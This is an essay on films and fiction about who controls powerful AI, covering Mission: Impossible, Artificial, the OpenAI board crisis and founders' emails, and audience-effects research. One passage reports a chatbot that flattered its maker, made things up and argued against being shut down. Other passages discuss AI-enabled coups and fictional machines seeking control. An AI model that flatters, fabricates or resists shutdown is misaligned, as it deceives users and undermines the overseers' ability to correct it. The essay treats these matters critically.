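| Caleb Nichols | Orders Rehoboam to erase itself | A few allies | A robot later controls most people |
| Ethan Hunt | Captures the Entity and walks off with it | His team | The film ends |
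| Harold Finch | Locks the Machine, later tries to destroy it | A handful of friends | A copy carries on |
| Helena | Burns the formula | Her maid, who has no idea what it is | The bargain is lost, and the robots can't reproduce |

### Personal rule or a refusal of power

Hunt spends most of two films insisting that nobody should control the Entity, but at the end he keeps it himself. This can be read as endorsing personal rule, provided the ruler is good enough. Late in the second film, Grace asks why he doesn't use the Entity to put the world right, and he tells her it is too dangerous. The Federalist's *Why Mission: Impossible — The Final Reckoning Should Have Killed Off Ethan Hunt* (2025) recounts her answer that he is the only person who can be trusted with that power. She acts on this belief in the last scene. The BFI's *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*, a *Sight and Sound*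 review, notes that she seems about to kiss him but instead gives him "temporal power over the fate of mankind", on what looks like a USB stick.

Luther's farewell message points the same way. According to The Federalist, he calls Hunt "the chosen one". Fandom's text of the message lacks that phrase, but it does describe Hunt's life as a calling and a destiny that touches every living thing. It also says that the people Hunt saves will never know it, because he belongs with those "who live and die in the shadows". Luther means this as praise, but people cannot remove a ruler they do not know about.

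The Federalist and Den of Geek's *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning Ending* object mainly on grounds of taste, finding a messiah less exciting than a spy. In the Den of Geek article's view, the director has pushed his "messianic interpretation" of Hunt to breaking point. CinemaBlend's *A Lot Of Mission: Impossible Fans Think The Final Reckoning Ending Is Open-Ended* gives a justification that the film doesn't for leaving the AI with Hunt. The captured Entity "needs a minder", and Hunt is the only person it can't persuade. The article also predicts that everyone who wants the Entity will pursue him across the world if he ever reappears, which is a good reason not to leave it with one man.

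Kritik Bakis' *Who's Afraid of the Anti-God?* (2025), an essay reprinted from the Christian magazine *Providence*, offers the opposite reading. It takes Hunt at his word and presents him as a Christ figure who resists the temptation of ultimate power. The leaders around him will not give up their weapons for fear that a rival might gain an edge, and his superiors want to control the Entity. Only he understands that no human being can be trusted with it. Much of the plot supports this reading. Hunt turns down Grace's suggestion, never gives the Entity an order, and takes no office or reward, and Kittridge gets nothing he can use.

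But the essay is wrong to say that Hunt destroys the Entity. SlashFilm's *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning Ending Explained* correctly describes it as contained, and GamesRadar points out that the film leaves open whether he goes on to destroy it or keeps it safe. The refusal reading needs a scene in which he smashes the drive, which the film-makers could have included but didn't.

They left it out on purpose. Christopher McQuarrie, who directed and co-wrote both films, explained the choice to the magazine *Empire*. Gizmodo's *Ethan Hunt Doesn't Die in the New 'Mission Impossible,' But They Considered It* reports that he had come to think destroying the Entity was hollow, because it wouldn't stop somebody else from making another. Experts had told him that only AI can now combat AI. He admitted that letting Hunt keep the Entity was "fully antithetical to everything we believed",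 but said that emotionally it was already there in the film.

This candid answer badly weakens the refusal reading. If only AI can fight AI, the captured Entity is valuable as a weapon, and Hunt holds it for the reason Kittridge would have given. The difference between them is then their character. The audience has watched Hunt risk his life for his friends in eight films and has seen Kittridge scheme in several of them, so the film hardly needs to argue for trusting Hunt over Kittridge.

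The two readings are closer than they look, because Hunt's reluctance qualifies him. In the *Republic*, Plato argued that the best-governed city is one whose rulers are least eager to rule, and he called the class from which they come guardians. Grace reasons in the same way. She gives Hunt the drive because he said no when she suggested using the Entity, and she would have had grounds to keep it from him if he had said yes. Peter Parker's story shows that this test can fail because reluctance can be faked. Peter is reluctant too, but Beck convincingly pretends to be when he at first tries to turn the glasses down.

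This reading may make too much of the drive. Tom Gunning, a film scholar, argues in Film Comment's *Impossible Reality* (2025) that the key and its attachments are a MacGuffin, Alfred Hitchcock's word for an object that matters only because the characters chase it. He thinks the plot is there to connect the stunts, and that audiences come to see a man hanging from an aeroplane. Like the *Providence* essay, he describes the device as the thing that destroys the Entity, which suggests that a viewer can thoroughly enjoy the film without noticing who owns the AI at the end. His argument is persuasive about the chase, but it explains less about the scene in Trafalgar Square, which has no stunt and would have worked just as well if Grace had come without the drive.

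In the other stories, the guardians tend to refuse control in the end, but none of them asks permission to do so. Caleb has the machine erase itself, and Helena makes sure that no one will ever use the formula again, so both decide for everybody. Destroying a machine on which billions depend is a single act, but it exercises as much power over them as keeping it.

### Courts, parliaments and committees

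In the best-known English-language versions of the story, a public body almost never ends the danger. This is an impression rather than a count, but the people in these institutions usually want the machine. Kittridge speaks for the American government when he tries to buy the key, and the governments in *R.U.R.* keep ordering robot soldiers. Once a writer has used institutions as the temptation, it is awkward to make them the solution. *The Final Reckoning* has an obvious place for an institutional solution. By the end, every nuclear power has lost its weapons to the Entity and got them back, so all of them have a reason to want the drive under joint guard. Nobody suggests this, and nobody outside Hunt's circle seems to know that the drive exists.

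*Person of Interest* takes institutions more seriously than most stories in the genre, and is gloomier about them. In the third season, the Machine gives Finch's team the number of a congressman who is about to help Samaritan's sponsors get access to the government's surveillance feeds. The team works out that the Machine wants them to kill him. Finch refuses, the congressman lives, and Samaritan gets its trial run. The congressman's decision matters, but he has made it privately and for the benefit of his backers. Later that season, a group of radicals puts Finch, Greer and several officials on trial for spying on the public, in one of the few scenes in the genre where the maker of such a machine has to explain himself to a jury. But the trial is a sham. Greer secretly founded the group, and he has the building bombed to frighten the government into switching Samaritan on.

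Other hearings come too late. In *Eagle Eye* (2008), a surveillance computer tries to kill the American president and most of his government. The defence secretary urges a congressional committee never to build another, but only after a few individuals have stopped the first. In *Captain America: Civil War*, the United Nations panel created in response to Ultron arrives after he is dead, and the film's most sympathetic hero, Steve Rogers, argues against the panel.

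In Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965), the solution was collective. Long before the story begins, people revolted, destroyed all thinking machines and banned new ones. The BFI review compares Hunt's campaign to this revolt, the Butlerian Jihad. One character's explanation of the revolt is an owner story, in which people handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but this only allowed other people with machines to enslave them. The ban has held for thousands of years, but it came from a holy war, and the society that keeps it is ruled by an emperor and his nobles.

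The clearest exception is an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, "The Measure of a Man" (1989). Bruce Maddox, a Starfleet scientist, wants to take apart the android officer Data to learn how to build more like him. Data resigns to avoid this, but Maddox claims Data can't because he is Starfleet's property. At the hearing that follows, Captain Picard defends Data and realizes that if Starfleet owned thousands of androids like him, it would have a race of slaves. The judge rules that Data may choose for himself. Data declines the procedure but tells Maddox he would be glad to help with his research later.

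Data is one officer on one ship, so the immediate stakes are much lower than in *The Final Reckoning*. The episode is still exciting without a chase or countdown. Each side has to give its reasons in front of the other, and the people who want to own the machine lose and accept the result.

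## Films about the heads of real AI companies

Luca Guadagnino's film *Artificial* (2026), with Andrew Garfield as Sam Altman, dramatises a real attempt to take a powerful AI out of one man's hands. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed Altman as chief executive. He was back within days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

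Earlier film-makers mostly invented their controllers, though characters such as Nathan in *Ex Machina* and the four friends in *Mountainhead* belong to a recognisable industry. Mother Jones counted four films about real technology executives due in autumn 2026. They include *Artificial* and *The Social Reckoning*, Aaron Sorkin's drama about Facebook and its head, Mark Zuckerberg. The other two are documentaries, *You Can See Everything*, about Elizabeth Holmes in the weeks before she went to prison for defrauding investors in her blood-testing company, and Alex Gibney's *Musk*.

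Filmmakers had already portrayed the heads of technology companies. Sorkin also wrote *The Social Network* (2010), about Facebook's beginnings, and the 2010s brought several films about Steve Jobs of Apple. Mother Jones describes those portraits as fairly forgiving, showing difficult people who damage a few relationships while making something remarkable. The new films are harsher, and *Artificial* is the one that applies the old plot about a world-changing machine to a man who still runs his company.

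### What reviewers saw in *Artificial*

The film premiered at the New York Film Festival on 5 October 2026. It opens in selected American cinemas on 25 December and more widely on 8 January, according to ABC Audio's *Andrew Garfield is Sam Altman in 'Artificial' official trailer* (2026). Until then, the festival reviews and trailers are the main sources on its content.

The Daily Beast's *Trumpy Billionaire Tried to Kill This Movie* gives the fullest outline of the plot. In 2003 a mathematical prodigy, Ilya Sutskever (Yura Borisov), walks into the Toronto office of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Sutskever believes he will live to see artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means a machine at least as capable as people in every area. Google funds their work, but Sutskever wants to move faster than Hinton thinks wise, which requires far more money. Altman and Elon Musk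 offer it after a dinner where Sutskever urges the guests to "Feel the AGI!"

Musk leaves when progress is slow. Altman brings in Mira Murati as a senior colleague, and everyone trusts the company's non-profit status to keep the work honest. Altman charms Sutskever, who is slow to notice that Altman is gathering power, selling the invention and ignoring warnings. Sutskever then persuades the board to dismiss Altman and replace him with Murati, but the attempt fails.

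In *Artificial*, as in *Metropolis*, the maker and the man who controls the money are two different people, though Sutskever, the maker, has none of Rotwang's malice. The story builds towards an attempt to take the AI away from the person who controls it, which makes the film a guardian story in which the guardian loses. Sutskever has only a board resolution to work with. He has no switch to turn the AI off, and no drive to trap it on like the one Ethan Hunt uses for the Entity.

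The trailer includes a version of the scene in which somebody warns the person in charge. Murati tells Altman that ChatGPT is producing misinformation and can manipulate people. "Mira, I'm aware," he replies, showing less worry than General Brewster does in *Terminator 3*. In another line from the trailer, quoted by Mother Jones, Garfield's Altman predicts that countries will fall and industries collapse, then adds, "And we get to be the ones to shepherd people into this new world." The word "shepherd" implies looking after people without asking them where they want to go.

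Reviewers disagree about how well this works. TheWrap's *'Artificial' Review* says the film attaches a previously abstract fear to particular living people who now have the resources to pursue their ambitions. It also stresses how carefully Simon Rich's script sets out the good intentions at the start. The Daily Beast describes an Altman who becomes less human as his control grows and who is as dishonest as his chatbot. ScreenAnarchy's *New York 2026 Review* (2026), the main dissent, objects that the film's argument depends on human moral failure, yet the film has very few genuine human exchanges and reduces Sutskever to a single trait.

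If *Artificial* places the danger only in Altman's character, viewers may conclude that OpenAI just needed a nicer chief executive. The film could avoid this by giving enough time to the company around him, but reviewers say little about whether it does.

In Filmweb's collection of first reactions, *Pierwsze reakcje na "Artificial" Luki Guadagnino* (2026), Joshua Rothkopf calls the film's vision as scary as the Cold War film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. He can only mean the mood, because the computer Colossus ends up ruling the world, and no reviewer reports anything similar in *Artificial*, which has to stop while the real events are still going on. A film about a living controller can show the person and the struggle for control, but it must leave the outcome to the audience's imagination. In the same collection, Jada Yuan complains of nearly the opposite problem, that the information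 in the film is already old.

### The subject's reply and the change of distributor

Altman told *Vanity Fair* that he didn't think the filmmakers were "going for accuracy," according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Insists He Had Nothing to Do With Amazon’s Decision*. He said it might still be a good film, and he praised Garfield's imitation of his walk. The crew had filmed outside his house, and when he went out for coffee one morning he found a man dressed as him, with the same backpack.

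Altman objected in particular to a shot in the trailer of his character entering an underground bunker lined with guns. Mother Jones reports that the teaser also shows a car that looks like the Batmobile. Altman has an obvious interest in discrediting the film, but he has a point here. Audiences expect a fictional owner to have such a car and bunker, much like Nathan's secluded house, but the trailer gives them to a real man. Viewers can't easily tell which details come from testimony and which from other films.

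The film's history has raised suspicion. Amazon MGM Studios developed it for about $40 million and planned to release it in early 2027. On 19 June 2026, four months after Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI, the studio dropped it. In its statement, Amazon MGM said only that another studio would serve the film better. TheWrap reported at the time that the studio denied the film's subject or tone had influenced the decision, and that Netflix and Focus Features then passed on it. *OpenAI film 'Artificial,' dropped by Amazon, finds a new home with Neon* (Coyle, 2026) reported on 30 June that Neon, an independent distributor, had bought the film after a bidding process.

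The Daily Beast blames Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, in its headline, but its review offers no evidence beyond the timing and the film's hostility to Altman. Altman told *Vanity Fair* that he played no part and never spoke to Bezos about it. Other studios' refusals suggest there may have been commercial reasons to hesitate, though those studios haven't explained their decisions either. The motive remains unknown, but a company with $50 billion committed to OpenAI could decide whether to release a caustic film about OpenAI's chief executive.

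### Two documentaries

The documentaries released earlier in 2026 also looked for the man in charge. *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, contrasts people who expect AI to end the world with people who expect it to give them superpowers. Roher, who is expecting his first child, tries to work out which group to believe. According to the Associated Press's *Dueling documentaries illuminate the promise and perils of artificial intelligence*, he interviewed dozens of people, including Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Zuckerberg and Musk would not take part.

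Amodei does not claim to be in control, though Roher may have hoped that one of the chief executives would. "This train isn't going to stop," Amodei says, and anyone who steps in front of it will get squished. This reverses the single-controller plot, because a man whom a film-maker might cast as the controller presents himself as unable to stop the technology. The image also excuses him, though Anthropic's delay in November 2026 showed that a company can at least slow its own work. But Amodei was talking about the technology as a whole, which no one firm can halt.

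Adam Bhala Lough wanted only one interview for *Deepfaking Sam Altman*, with Altman himself. He explains in *A filmmaker deepfaked Sam Altman for his movie about AI* (Nolan, 2026) that he had a premonition that Altman would become as big as Steve Jobs. He therefore chose Altman for his fame, or expected fame, rather than for his control over AI. Altman ignored his emails and calls for months, so Lough had an engineer in India build a "Sam Bot" that imitated him. Lough felt entitled to do this because OpenAI had released a chatbot that sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson after she had refused to lend it her voice.

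Lough set out to make a film about an owner, but the bot became its main subject. Its replies flattered him and included things it had made up. When he considered switching it off for good, it produced an argument for keeping it running "for the sake of the greater good". The scene resembles the one in *2001: A Space Odyssey* in which HAL pleads with the astronaut who is removing its memory modules. It is weak evidence that the software wanted anything, since chatbots learn from human writing, which includes many stories about computers that plead. Lough gave the bot to Altman and doesn't know what happened to it.

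### Worry about a few people

J. M. Tyree, who teaches cinema at Virginia Commonwealth University and edits *Film Quarterly*, attributes these films to a fear that a handful of people hold too much power at almost everyone else's expense. Popular films reflect the anxieties of their day, he told the news agency AFP in The Straits Times' *Hollywood’s fresh take on Big Tech titans*. He added that audiences have lost faith in the very rich men who run technology companies and suspect that their products do society little good.

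Tyree interprets the films but does not survey the people who watch them. *Artificial* has so far played mainly to festival audiences, and a director's anger does not show that the public is angry. Polls on technology companies are consistent with Tyree's reading, but they would be even if no one had made these films.

The four autumn films also fit his explanation unevenly. *Musk* and *The Social Reckoning* fit it well, since both show men with enough power to affect American government policy. Holmes fits poorly, because her machine didn't work and her power lasted only while investors believed in it. In the same article, the critic Monica Castillo gives a broader explanation that covers Holmes. She says that people who once looked like heroes have let the public down, and that film-makers want somebody to be held accountable. Guadagnino's own remarks are closer to Tyree's. He told the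 magazine *Vulture* that powerful people must be aware of their responsibility to the community, an appeal to conscience that would leave their power intact.

### Why Altman came back

On paper, OpenAI bears little resemblance to the story of one person controlling a powerful AI. In November 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman emailed Musk a plan for a non-profit whose bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. By 2023 OpenAI had a profit-making arm and a lot of outside money, but the non-profit board still governed the whole company. Most of the directors were independent, and the independent directors held no shares.

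The board used its main power and fired Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, which hindered their work, and that they had lost confidence in him. The four remaining directors were Sutskever and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

More detail came out in spring 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that Toner testified that the dismissal had no single cause. She described a pattern that included problems with honesty and resistance to the board's oversight, and said the move to dismiss Altman began when Sutskever confided his concerns. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives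 against one another. Altman rejected the description.

The dismissal failed because the staff would not accept it. According to Entrepreneur, 95 percent of them signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned. Sutskever also signed a letter of support, and he testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

According to The Daily Beast, *Artificial* treats Altman's return as the inevitable victory of greed and ego over good intentions. The record supports a less personal reading. Altman was not in sole control, because he could not have reinstated himself and needed the consent of nearly everyone who worked for him. But this is limited comfort to anyone who was relying on the board, the one body with a formal duty to humanity, because the board gave way. The employees had their own jobs to consider and, unlike the directors, had not been chosen to look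 after the public's interest.

The reviews of *Artificial* make Sutskever sound like a lonelier idealist than he was. He confirmed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI is worth about $7 billion, the Miami Herald reports, and Greg Brockman, another founder, put his own at close to $30 billion.

### Investors, courts and rivals

Investors and others besides the board can also restrain a chief executive, but films tend to leave them out because they are hard to film. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that his company had aimed for a $92 billion return on its investment in OpenAI. A shareholder with that much at stake can put pressure on the chief executive, though not necessarily to be more cautious.

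Courts and regulators can also step in, though usually late. Musk's suit was partly about whether Altman and Brockman broke a charitable trust when they restructured OpenAI so that its non-profit board, as Fortune (2026) explains, no longer had sole control over the profit-making arm. The jury did not decide that question, which is close to the one raised in *Artificial*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that, after three weeks of evidence, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Musk said he would appeal. The judge had made clear early on that she did not want a debate about the dangers of AI.

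The old plot fits real AI companies poorly, mainly because they have rivals. In *Colossus* the American and Soviet machines soon join forces, whereas OpenAI still competes with Google, Musk's xAI and Anthropic, which was founded by seven former OpenAI leaders. No chief executive can dictate to the world while several others sell something similar. Competition also gives each of them a reason to hurry. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved a 200-year-old mathematical problem. Mother Jones reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster complained that the company had rushed to solve it after learning of progress he and a colleague at Anthropic had made. OpenAI replied that rumours of a solution had inspired it to try, and that it only later realized where the colleague worked.

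The films exaggerate only slightly when they suggest that one man decides. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the trial was a reminder of how far AI's future depends on "a remarkably small group of powerful tech figures and their personal rivalries". A few people who dislike one another are a better safeguard than a single controller, but this still leaves the decisions to very few people.

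### The founders' emails of 2017

In 2017, six years before the dismissal, OpenAI's founders put in writing the fear that one person would own a powerful AI, so screenwriters did not invent it. The founders had concluded by then that building AGI would take billions of dollars, and they were negotiating over a new for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) published the correspondence.

On 13 September 2017 Musk set out his terms. He would have the right to appoint four directors, against three seats for Sutskever, Brockman and Altman, and would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He said this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 people, or to 16 if it "really ends up deciding the fate of the world". He would then have a quarter of the votes. He wrote that if everyone else were against him by then, "we should probably lose."

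A week later, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want that, but he had also insisted on being chief executive, a job he claimed to hate, so that everyone would know who was in charge. Musk feared that Hassabis might create "an AGI dictatorship", and they argued that it made no sense to guard against that with a structure that would let Musk become a dictator himself. Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit.

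Musk reasons like a guardian here. He distrusted the people who might otherwise get the machine, so he wanted to hold it himself for a while. Ethan Hunt walks away from Trafalgar Square with the AI for the same reason, though nobody in the film objects, as someone did to Musk by email.

During the lawsuit, OpenAI chose which messages to publish and put them under a heading about what Musk had wanted, so the selection should be read with some caution. The quoted sentences are not in doubt, since ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes the same emails as part of the court case. It is harder to know whether Musk would have let his control lapse. Altman, who was defending himself against Musk, testified that Musk would not sign a contract committing him to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat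 With Musk* (2026). He also said that when the founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk suggested it might pass to his children. Altman told the same jury that OpenAI began partly because "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person".

In "Honest Thoughts", the two founders are nearly as uneasy about Altman, which OpenAI's commentary on the emails does not mention. They told him they could not fully trust his judgement in the negotiation. They didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and they asked whether AGI was truly his main motive and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that they had not pressed the question of control earlier because they thought their own shares were good enough. People in "With Folded Hands" make the same mistake when they sign away their independence for free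 housework.

The film's script seems to include some of this language. Movieplayer.it's *Ufficiale! Andrew Garfield nel cast di Artificial di Luca Guadagnino* cites a report on a draft in which Murati jokes that Musk isn't so bad, for a dictator. The finished film may not include the line.

Musk had told his colleagues that their ability to leave was their greatest power. In the email, Sutskever and Brockman disagreed, arguing that once the company was close to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual, so a threat to leave would count for little. In November 2023, a threat to leave did decide the outcome of the crisis at OpenAI. It worked because 95 percent of the staff made it together and the company could not yet do without them.

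### If a leader needs fewer people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could reduce a leader's need for other people's cooperation. Rulers and executives have always depended on subordinates who might refuse an order, as the officer in the silo does at the start of *WarGames*. If machines can do the subordinates' work, a refusal is much less likely to stop the leader.

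If AI had been writing OpenAI's code and running its experiments in 2023, the company could have survived a walkout, and the staff could not have reversed the board's decision to remove Altman. Replacing people with AI strengthens whoever can give the AI orders, whether that is a board, a chief executive or a government. It therefore matters more who holds legal and technical authority over the system than it did then, when employees could overrule the board. Fiction's single controller also becomes somewhat less far-fetched, because Nathan's isolation in *Ex Machina* was unrealistic mainly because one man could not do so much without colleagues.

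Altman told *Forbes* that an AI model could eventually replace him as head of OpenAI and that he would never stand in its way. *Westworld* had already shown a similar arrangement in the character Serac, who repeats lines he receives from an AI through an earpiece.

### When technologists like the cautionary tale

A film meant to warn the heads of AI companies may inspire them instead. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of technology at the University of Washington, told The New Zealand Herald that technology enthusiasts sometimes seem to take cautionary tales as inspiration. Many people in Silicon Valley grew up absorbed in science fiction, and she thinks it feeds the industry's optimism. She found that those who came of age between the 1950s and the early 1970s were often fans of Tom Swift, the young inventor in a series of adventure books.

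The article gives two recent examples. Musk has named *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* as an inspiration, though Douglas Adams's novels make fun of wealth and technology and open with the demolition of the Earth. Altman has talked about *Her* (2013) as a model for real AI. The film's hero falls in love with a charming AI companion and drifts away from other people.

O'Mara qualifies the claim with "sometimes", and two famous men are too few to generalize from. People can also like a story without missing its point. *Her* shows both an attractive voice interface and a lonely man, and an engineer could sensibly want to build the interface without causing the loneliness. Still, the examples suggest that a warning can fail when the dangerous thing is also the most appealing thing on the screen. *Artificial* may run that risk. ScreenAnarchy disliked much of the film but found Garfield's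 Altman so charming that a viewer can't help wanting to be loved by him.

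## Whether such stories change what audiences think

O'Mara was talking about people who build technology, but most people who watch *The Terminator* or *Ex Machina* will never run an AI company. Such a film might frighten them, make the machine look exciting, or leave them much as they were, and we can't tell which from the plot alone. Psychologists and political scientists have studied this with surveys, experiments and interviews, mostly in the United States.

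Many people learn about AI from films and television, but they don't necessarily believe what they see. Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019 for *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*. Forty percent said they had learned about AI from films or television shows, and only 13 percent mentioned using products that contain it. One Australian thought AI might be "the beginning of the end (a la Terminator)".

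### Three ways a story could work

The oldest explanation is cultivation theory, which the communication researchers George Gerbner and Larry Gross set out in 1976. They argued that people who repeatedly see the same picture of the world gradually come to believe it is accurate. They were writing about television as a whole, but later researchers have applied the theory to single genres, including science fiction.

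Banks (2020), in *Optimus Primed*, explains how stories might shape what people think of robots. People have a "mental model" of a robot, a set of linked ideas about what it is and how it behaves. Someone who keeps seeing silver, human-shaped robots attack people in stories may come to link the look with the violence, and may then expect trouble from a real silver robot that has done nothing wrong. By the same logic, someone who grew up with Rotwang, Tony Stark and Nathan might assume, without ever hearing an argument for it, that a powerful AI naturally belongs to one man.

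Narrative transportation, or absorption in a story, could work much faster. A viewer caught up in Forbin's struggle with Colossus isn't looking for holes in the premise, and so resists the film's message less. Researchers measure absorption by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "The narrative affected me emotionally". If the theory is right, a single viewing may be enough to change somebody's mind, and the most absorbed viewers should change the most.

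A story can also give people an example to use when they think and talk about something unfamiliar. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) takes this idea from the sociologist William Gamson, who treated media content as material that people use in conversation. A person can say "like Skynet" to explain an idea quickly without finding the *Terminator* films believable. A survey of beliefs alone would miss this kind of influence.

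### What frequent viewers think

If dark films gradually make people afraid, people who watch a lot of science fiction should be more hostile to the technologies in it. In February 2024, researchers tested this in a national online survey of 1,015 American adults. They asked how often people watched science fiction, how immersed they felt while watching, and how closely they followed science and technology news. They then asked about two technologies that do not exist: uploading a human mind to a computer, and terraforming, which means changing another planet so that people can live on it.

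Frequent viewers of science fiction were more favourable to mind uploading. Each step up a four-step scale of viewing went with about 0.3 of a point more support on a five-point scale, after the researchers allowed for age, income, politics and other differences. Frequent viewers were also somewhat more favourable to terraforming, but this link was explained by absorption, as viewers who felt immersed tended to support it. People who rarely watched science fiction automatically scored zero for absorption, which makes viewing and absorption hard to separate. Following science news predicted support for both technologies more strongly than watching science fiction did.

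This goes against the simple claim that such films make audiences afraid, because mind uploading seldom goes well on screen. In *Transcendence* it leads to Evelyn Caster's death, and in one episode of *Black Mirror* a man keeps copied minds as prisoners and servants. One possible explanation is that even a frightening film shows the technology working and lets viewers imagine using it. *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), a horror film about virtual reality, helped to create enthusiasm for the technology.

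Neither of these technologies is AI, though mind uploading comes close. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and Paintsil, 2022) reports a national survey about AI itself, in which people who watched science fiction also tended to be more supportive of it.

These surveys can't show that the films caused the attitudes. A woman who has loved computers since she was at school might go to see *Transcendence* because it is about a mind inside a computer, and favour research on mind uploading for the same reason. The survey would record her as a frequent viewer with favourable views, although no film has changed her mind. Enough people like her would produce the whole correlation. The paper on the 2024 survey acknowledges that influence could run in either direction, but says it is unlikely that many people feel strongly enough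 about terraforming to choose films on that basis. But a general liking for technology could lead people both to watch the films and to favour terraforming, and the question about science news probably captures only part of that liking.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had earlier found the opposite tendency among frequent viewers on a different subject, autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. They describe their 2018 study in Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for the public. Campaigners for a ban call the weapons "killer robots", and opponents of a ban complain that the phrase exploits films to scare people. Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about the weapons, sometimes using the phrase. They also asked which of a list of popular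 films and series people had seen. Half the sample answered that question before the questions about weapons, so that science fiction would be fresh in their minds, and half answered it afterwards.

Calling the weapons "killer robots" made no significant difference to how many people opposed them, and neither did asking about films first. But people who had seen a great deal of science fiction were more opposed than others, and even more so if they had answered the film questions first. Their greater opposition in general might have come before the films, which is also a problem with the 2024 survey. The extra opposition after the film questions is better evidence of an effect, because Young and Carpenter decided the order of the questions. However, it appeared only among those who had seen the most science fiction, and results from a small part of a sample often fail to replicate.

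When people in the sample explained their objections in their own words, they gave moral and tactical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction. Young and Carpenter conclude that most of the opposition is a response to the weapons themselves, not to films about them.

Science fiction fans are warmer than average towards AI and mind uploading but cooler towards armed robots. This would make sense if fans care what a machine is for, but not if films simply raise or lower people's fear of technology.

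Banks's own study also gives only limited support to cultivation. She asked 410 American adults what a robot is, what it looks like and how it works. They then named as many robot characters as they could remember, up to nine, and watched a video of a real robot. The characters people remembered had little connection with their ideas of what robots are. But those who felt sympathy for fictional robots tended to judge the real one differently as a social being. Banks suggests that viewers carry over feelings about robots more readily than facts, although her evidence for this, too, is a correlation.

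### One film or one story at a time

In an experiment, chance decides who sees a film, so people who already like computers are no more likely to see it than anyone else. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, describes an experiment that randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two complete feature films. Twenty-nine saw *Robot & Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory befriends the robot that looks after him. The other 27 saw *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), about journalists who interview a man who says he is building a time machine.

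Students who had watched the robot film had a much clearer idea of what a care robot could do for an old person. The difference was one point on a five-point scale right after the film, and almost as large two weeks later. They were not significantly more willing to use such a robot at either time.

Appel and colleagues nonetheless argue for an indirect effect. The film gave students a clearer idea of care robots, students with a clearer idea were more likely to feel that the robots fitted their own values, and those students were more willing to use them. The random assignment supports only the first link. The others are correlations, so a student who already liked the idea of robots might score highly on all three measures. The sample was also small, so the study could have missed a moderate overall effect.

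Students found the two films equally absorbing, with average scores of about 5.2 out of 7, and the researchers found no sign that the film had affected the more absorbed students differently. *Robot & Frank* was also a gentle film to test. It is an owner story on a very small scale, since the robot helps Frank with his burglaries, but few viewers would leave worried about who controls care robots. Appel and colleagues suggest that a story in which a dangerous technology results from human hubris might have produced more negative attitudes. *Colossus* and *Avengers: Age of Ultron* roughly fit that description.

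In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) studied darker, more political fiction. They ran three experiments with *The Hunger Games*, in which an autocratic president controls a poor population by making children fight to the death on television. Some participants first read passages from the story and watched nearly 18 minutes of film clips. Participants rated how far various actions are justified "if a government is perceived as unjust", on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The table gives the average ratings across all three experiments for 550 people who either saw *The Hunger Games* or saw nothing before answering.

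| Action against an unjust government | Saw nothing | Saw *The Hunger Games* |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 74 | 73 |
| Property damage | 28 | 34 |
| Cyberattacks | 30 | 34 |
| Violent protest | 21 | 27 |
| Armed rebellion | 20 | 27 |

Viewers became somewhat more willing to justify violence but no more willing to justify peaceful lawbreaking, which most people already accepted. Even after the film, the average rating for armed rebellion was well below the midpoint of the scale.

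For the first experiment, Jones and Paris recruited 272 people online and, for comparison, showed one group *Divergent*, another dystopian series, which had much the same effect. For the second, they recruited 408 students from 28 colleges and showed some of them car crashes and fist fights from the *Fast & Furious* films. This tested whether exciting violence alone would make people approve of political violence, as they explain in The Critical Flame's *How Dystopian Narratives Can Incite Real-World Radicalism*. It did not, so the story around the violence seems to matter.

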